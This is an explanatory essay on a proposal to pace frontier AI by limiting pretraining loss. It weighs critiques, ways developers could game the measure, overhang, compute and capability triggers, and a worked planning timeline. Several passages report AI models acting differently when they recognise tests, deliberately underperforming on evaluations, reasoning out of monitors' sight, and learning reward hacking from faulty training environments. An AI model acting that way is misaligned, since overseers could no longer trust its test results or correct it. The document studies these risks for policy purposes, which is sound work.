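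OpenAI's record only partly supports the first step. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the falls in loss first to fluent conversation, then to expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently to results on open mathematics problems. But the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved greatly while their loss stayed almost constant.

The range of 0.68 to 0.70 has weaker support. It is an extrapolation from a few recent models by one company, tested on that company's code, and no known mechanism connects those values with any ability. The range seems best treated as an informed guess that the next large fall in loss will bring surprises too.

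The third step is probably the best reason to use loss. If models can recognise tests, they may behave differently during them, which makes the results less trustworthy. A base model's loss on fixed text is much less affected by such changes in behaviour. OpenAI researchers also found that models with lower loss reason better without written steps, so monitors that read those steps may miss more as loss falls.

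OpenAI could soon reach a limit set at 0.70. Its unreleased internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain report, it would reach 0.70 about 11 weeks later. This estimate is rough because that rate describes released models.

Stanciuc points out that Pachocki doesn't give the level or starting date of the first limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that he doesn't say who would judge whether a developer has crossed it. Even so, the idea has support outside OpenAI, with Mowshowitz quoting Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

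### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, and reply to each.

- Losses are difficult to compare between developers. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on. A fall of 0.03, for example, doesn't tell a developer whether to strengthen its defences against hacking or against biological misuse. Larsen and colleagues see this as a problem only for deciding when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now, because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate.
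- The entropy floor is unknown. They give the same reply.
- Loss leaves out advances made after pretraining. They accept this one, and think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then build smarter AIs even if developers kept to the limit.

These replies work for people who already want a slowdown. Someone who wants to slow down only when danger is near still needs to know where the danger starts, and the second and third weaknesses remain serious for them.

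Comparing the loss of different developers' models depends partly on the units used. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's shorter tokens would make its models look closer than OpenAI's to any limit set per token. At 0.70 nats per token, a model whose tokens average 4 bytes uses 0.25 bits per byte, while one whose tokens average 3 bytes uses 0.34 and is much worse at prediction. Three defenders of the proposal replied that it wasn't yet specific and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. The adjustment is simple because developers can report bits per byte on the same text, but keeping that text out of everyone's training data for several years would be harder.

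### Gaming the measure

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that perplexity is very "Goodhartable", a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit some would want a capable model with a high measured loss, and Stein-Perlman thinks they could easily get one.

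As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues note that a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter.

A less obvious version needs only a small change. Suppose a symbol makes up one in 500 tokens of the test text, and a model normally gives it a probability of 1/2 where it occurs. The developer trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million instead. The loss on each occurrence then rises by 13.1 nats, and the average loss rises by 13.1/500, or about 0.026. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would have a measured loss of 0.716 and stay on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. A short round of later training could restore the symbol's normal probability.

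Kaplan describes methods that look more like ordinary engineering choices, as 机器之心 reports:

- Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change how it does this, or measure the loss first and finish the reduction later.
- It could add a second training objective, which competes with predicting the next token.
- It could train a text diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several passes, so the usual loss doesn't directly apply.
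- It could let the format of the test text drift away from the format of its training data.

Kaplan argues that these changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning. The developer also gives up almost nothing by making them, because neither customers nor staff use the pretraining loss for anything. A developer that wanted to lower its score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could detect a lie more easily. This seems too favourable to the index, because a developer could also lower its score by testing with a weak scaffold, which leaves the product unchanged.

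Davidmanheim replies to Stein-Perlman that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, although deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Larsen and colleagues expect that someone would notice the worst cases and that developers could then improve the standard. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. Auditors could also compare a new model with an older one token by token. In the rare symbol example, they would easily see that the whole increase came from one kind of token.

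Changes with an honest purpose are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues mention predicting several tokens at once, predicting masked words, and switching to an unusual tokenizer. A developer might do any of these to get a better model, so an auditor would find it hard to call them cheating even if the loss on the official test went up.

### How a limit would change development

Even if nobody gamed the measure, a limit based on it would change what developers work on. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan worries that developers would respond by applying much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They could even move some ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

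Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can strengthen bad behaviour and teach the model to pursue scores for their own sake. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

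Kaplan also gives results from an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audit also didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning on a fixed base model, which is the comparison needed to test Kaplan's argument.

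Stronger base models also pose a risk, since they may do more reasoning that they never write down. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models that developers use as monitors will also get stronger with better pretraining. Stronger monitors help when the evidence of misconduct is in a model's actions, but they still can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

A limit on training runs would also leave research free to continue, and Lorica notes that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. Suppose a limit holds the loss at 0.70 for six months while research continues at a pace that would have lowered it by 0.08. When the limit ends, the next model could have a loss of 0.62, and testers would face six months of progress at once. The same could happen sooner if someone leaked or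 stole the methods. Stein-Perlman thinks this makes limits on models a fundamentally bad way to slow down, and adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang, and that the overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They think the proposal is good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI, and would like it much better if it also limited research on pretraining methods. Davidmanheim agrees with Stein-Perlman that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, and would rather first stop all training until developers agree on rules.

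One of the rival proposals limits how much compute a company spends on improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work should count. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, and they mostly ignore activities that use little compute. A rule like this would slow research as well as training, so it would leave fewer unused methods. But someone would have to classify a company's internal projects, and that classification is much harder to check than a single number.

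### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that cover the rest of development:

- a capability index, which developers would calculate after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still has a human involved.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models, which matters because a company's strongest internal model is the most likely to speed up its research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators, according to 机器之心. Kaplan also connects these measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to build stronger AI.

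Some of these measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute.

Together, Kaplan's measures address the objection about reinforcement learning and part of the objection about research. But someone would still have to set a threshold by deciding what index score or speed-up in research is too high, just as someone would have to choose a loss value for Pachocki's.

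### Four possible triggers

Loss competes with three other measures that a rule could use to decide when a model needs stricter treatment.

| Trigger | What it measures | When a developer can know it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training, from the plan | Better methods produce stronger models with the same compute |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts held-out text | Forecast before training, measured during and after pretraining | Misses post-training, and is easy to worsen on purpose |
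| Capability index | General performance on many benchmarks | After post-training | Can hide a single dangerous ability |
| Direct test | Success at a dangerous task or a close substitute | After post-training, with rougher versions earlier | Misses abilities that nobody tests |

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶. A major advantage of compute is that developers must plan and pay for it in advance, so regulators can know about a large run before it starts.

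A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. Kaplan states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available. A rule that applied the American threshold to each model separately would miss most of them. Kaplan doesn't say how many were below the EU's threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, and Anthropic has asked since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

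Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1·10²⁵ in two years and 3.7·10²⁴ in three. Loss doesn't have this problem, because it falls whether the improvement comes from more compute or from better methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts it is exactly the right metric.

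A capability index includes the gains from post-training, but a developer can calculate it only once the model exists, when staff may already be using it and someone could steal the weights. The index can also hide a jump in one ability, as OpenAI's results on the hardest British cyber range suggest. Scores also depend on how testers run the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a coding test could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. If a rule took effect at 60% on one such test, the choice of hardware could determine whether the rule applied.

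Direct tests come closest to measuring the abilities that danger thresholds describe. When a model breaks into a realistic network, evaluators don't need a formula to infer the ability from the result. But it is hard to know what a result covers. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that answers virology exam questions has shown that it knows virology, but not that it can guide someone through laboratory work.

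When a model fails a test, the result is harder to interpret than when it passes. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used a poor scaffold or too few attempts, or the model may have underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. Good tests also take time to build, and Kinniment and colleagues find that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve quickly. Loss could still fall measurably after a model had passed all its developer's tests, which is a good reason to keep measuring it.

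### Why a danger threshold isn't only a property of the model

All four triggers describe a model or its training, but the harm a model can do also depends on who uses it, with what equipment, and against what defences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

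A model that knows the right procedure may give a beginner little practical help. The beginner still has to handle the materials, notice when something has gone wrong, and ask a useful question about it. We cannot tell from a model's loss on biology text how much of this the beginner will manage.

The trial supports a fairly narrow claim. It doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who may be better able to use a model's advice, or the much stronger models of late 2026. A trial of this size could also miss a moderate effect. If half of the participants had AI help and 10% of those without it finished the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the trial would usually fail to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

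Access matters as much as the size of the effect. Suppose a model raises a malicious user's chance of success from 1% to 2%. With the same model and the same loss, the expected number of additional successes depends on how many such people can use it. If 100 can, it is one. If the developer publishes the weights and 10,000 people use the model, it is 100. If the developer instead offers the model as a service to the same 10,000 people and blocks 95% of them, it is 5.

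A developer could cross a danger threshold without any further training, for example by releasing weights or removing a safeguard. It could also make a more capable model acceptable by limiting access or giving defenders time to prepare. Loss can help predict when a developer will have to make these decisions, but making them requires information that loss doesn't provide.

### A worked decision

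Suppose a developer's latest model has a loss of 0.76 nats per token on a fixed set of code. The developer expects its next base model to finish pretraining in four months and forecasts a loss of 0.71, with a standard error of 0.01. Post-training will take two more months. Developers have agreed on a first limit of 0.70.

The forecast loss is above the limit, but if the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that the actual loss will be below it. If preparing unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as being unprepared, preparing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10%. The developer should therefore plan for a model with a loss of 0.69, two standard errors below the forecast. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, that model would be about seven weeks ahead of expectations, so it may need the tests intended for its successor.

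Next, the developer should choose tests based on how close the current model is to each dangerous ability, since the loss forecast doesn't help with this choice. If the current model gets 85% of steps right in a 20-step hacking task, it should finish about 4% of attempts, and a rise to 93% per step would bring that to 23%. If it gets half the steps right in a 20-step biology task, it will almost never finish, and even 70% per step would leave it below 0.1%. In that case, the developer should run hacking tests first and most often. The methods for measuring abilities too weak to show up in ordinary scores can improve these estimates. Some testers should also work without a fixed list of tasks, because Pachocki may be right that the next surprising ability is one nobody tests for.

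| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Now | An outside tester fixes the test text and scores the older models on it. The developer tests the current model step by step and starts recruiting novices for a laboratory trial. |
| Month 2 | The developer updates the loss forecast from checkpoints and fine-tunes one of them on the hacking tasks. |
| Month 4 | The outside tester measures the final loss and looks for signs of gaming. The developer samples the base model repeatedly on the most worrying tasks. |
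| Months 4 to 6 | The developer repeats the direct tests after each major stage of post-training and checks whether the model can evade monitoring. |
| Month 6 | Outside evaluators run the full set of tests with the best available scaffold, before staff use the model for research. |
| Months 6 to 8 | Novices take part in the laboratory trial with the finished model. |

If the forecast in month 2 has moved towards 0.70, the developer can shorten the run but should leave some margin, because the loss falls quickly when the learning rate drops near the end.

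The laboratory trial can't finish before month 8. The developer can wait for the result before releasing the model, or release it in month 6 with the safeguards it would use if the result were bad. It shouldn't release the model with weaker safeguards just because the loss stayed above 0.70. Developers agreed on that figure, but no experiment has shown that danger begins there. A loss of 0.69 would therefore break the agreement without showing that the model is dangerous.

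If the model passes its tests in month 6, the result applies only to that version with those tools. Another month of reinforcement learning could change what the model can do while its pretraining loss stayed at 0.71, so the developer would have to repeat the tests. The developer also couldn't assume that a competitor's model with a loss of 0.71 is equally safe, even if both losses were measured on the same text and in the same units.

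If the loss came out at 0.74, three standard errors worse than forecast, that would be a poor reason to cancel the hacking tests. A miss that large suggests that something differed from the plan, such as the training data, the tokenizer or how the developer measured the loss. Any of these changes could have raised the loss without making the model worse at hacking.
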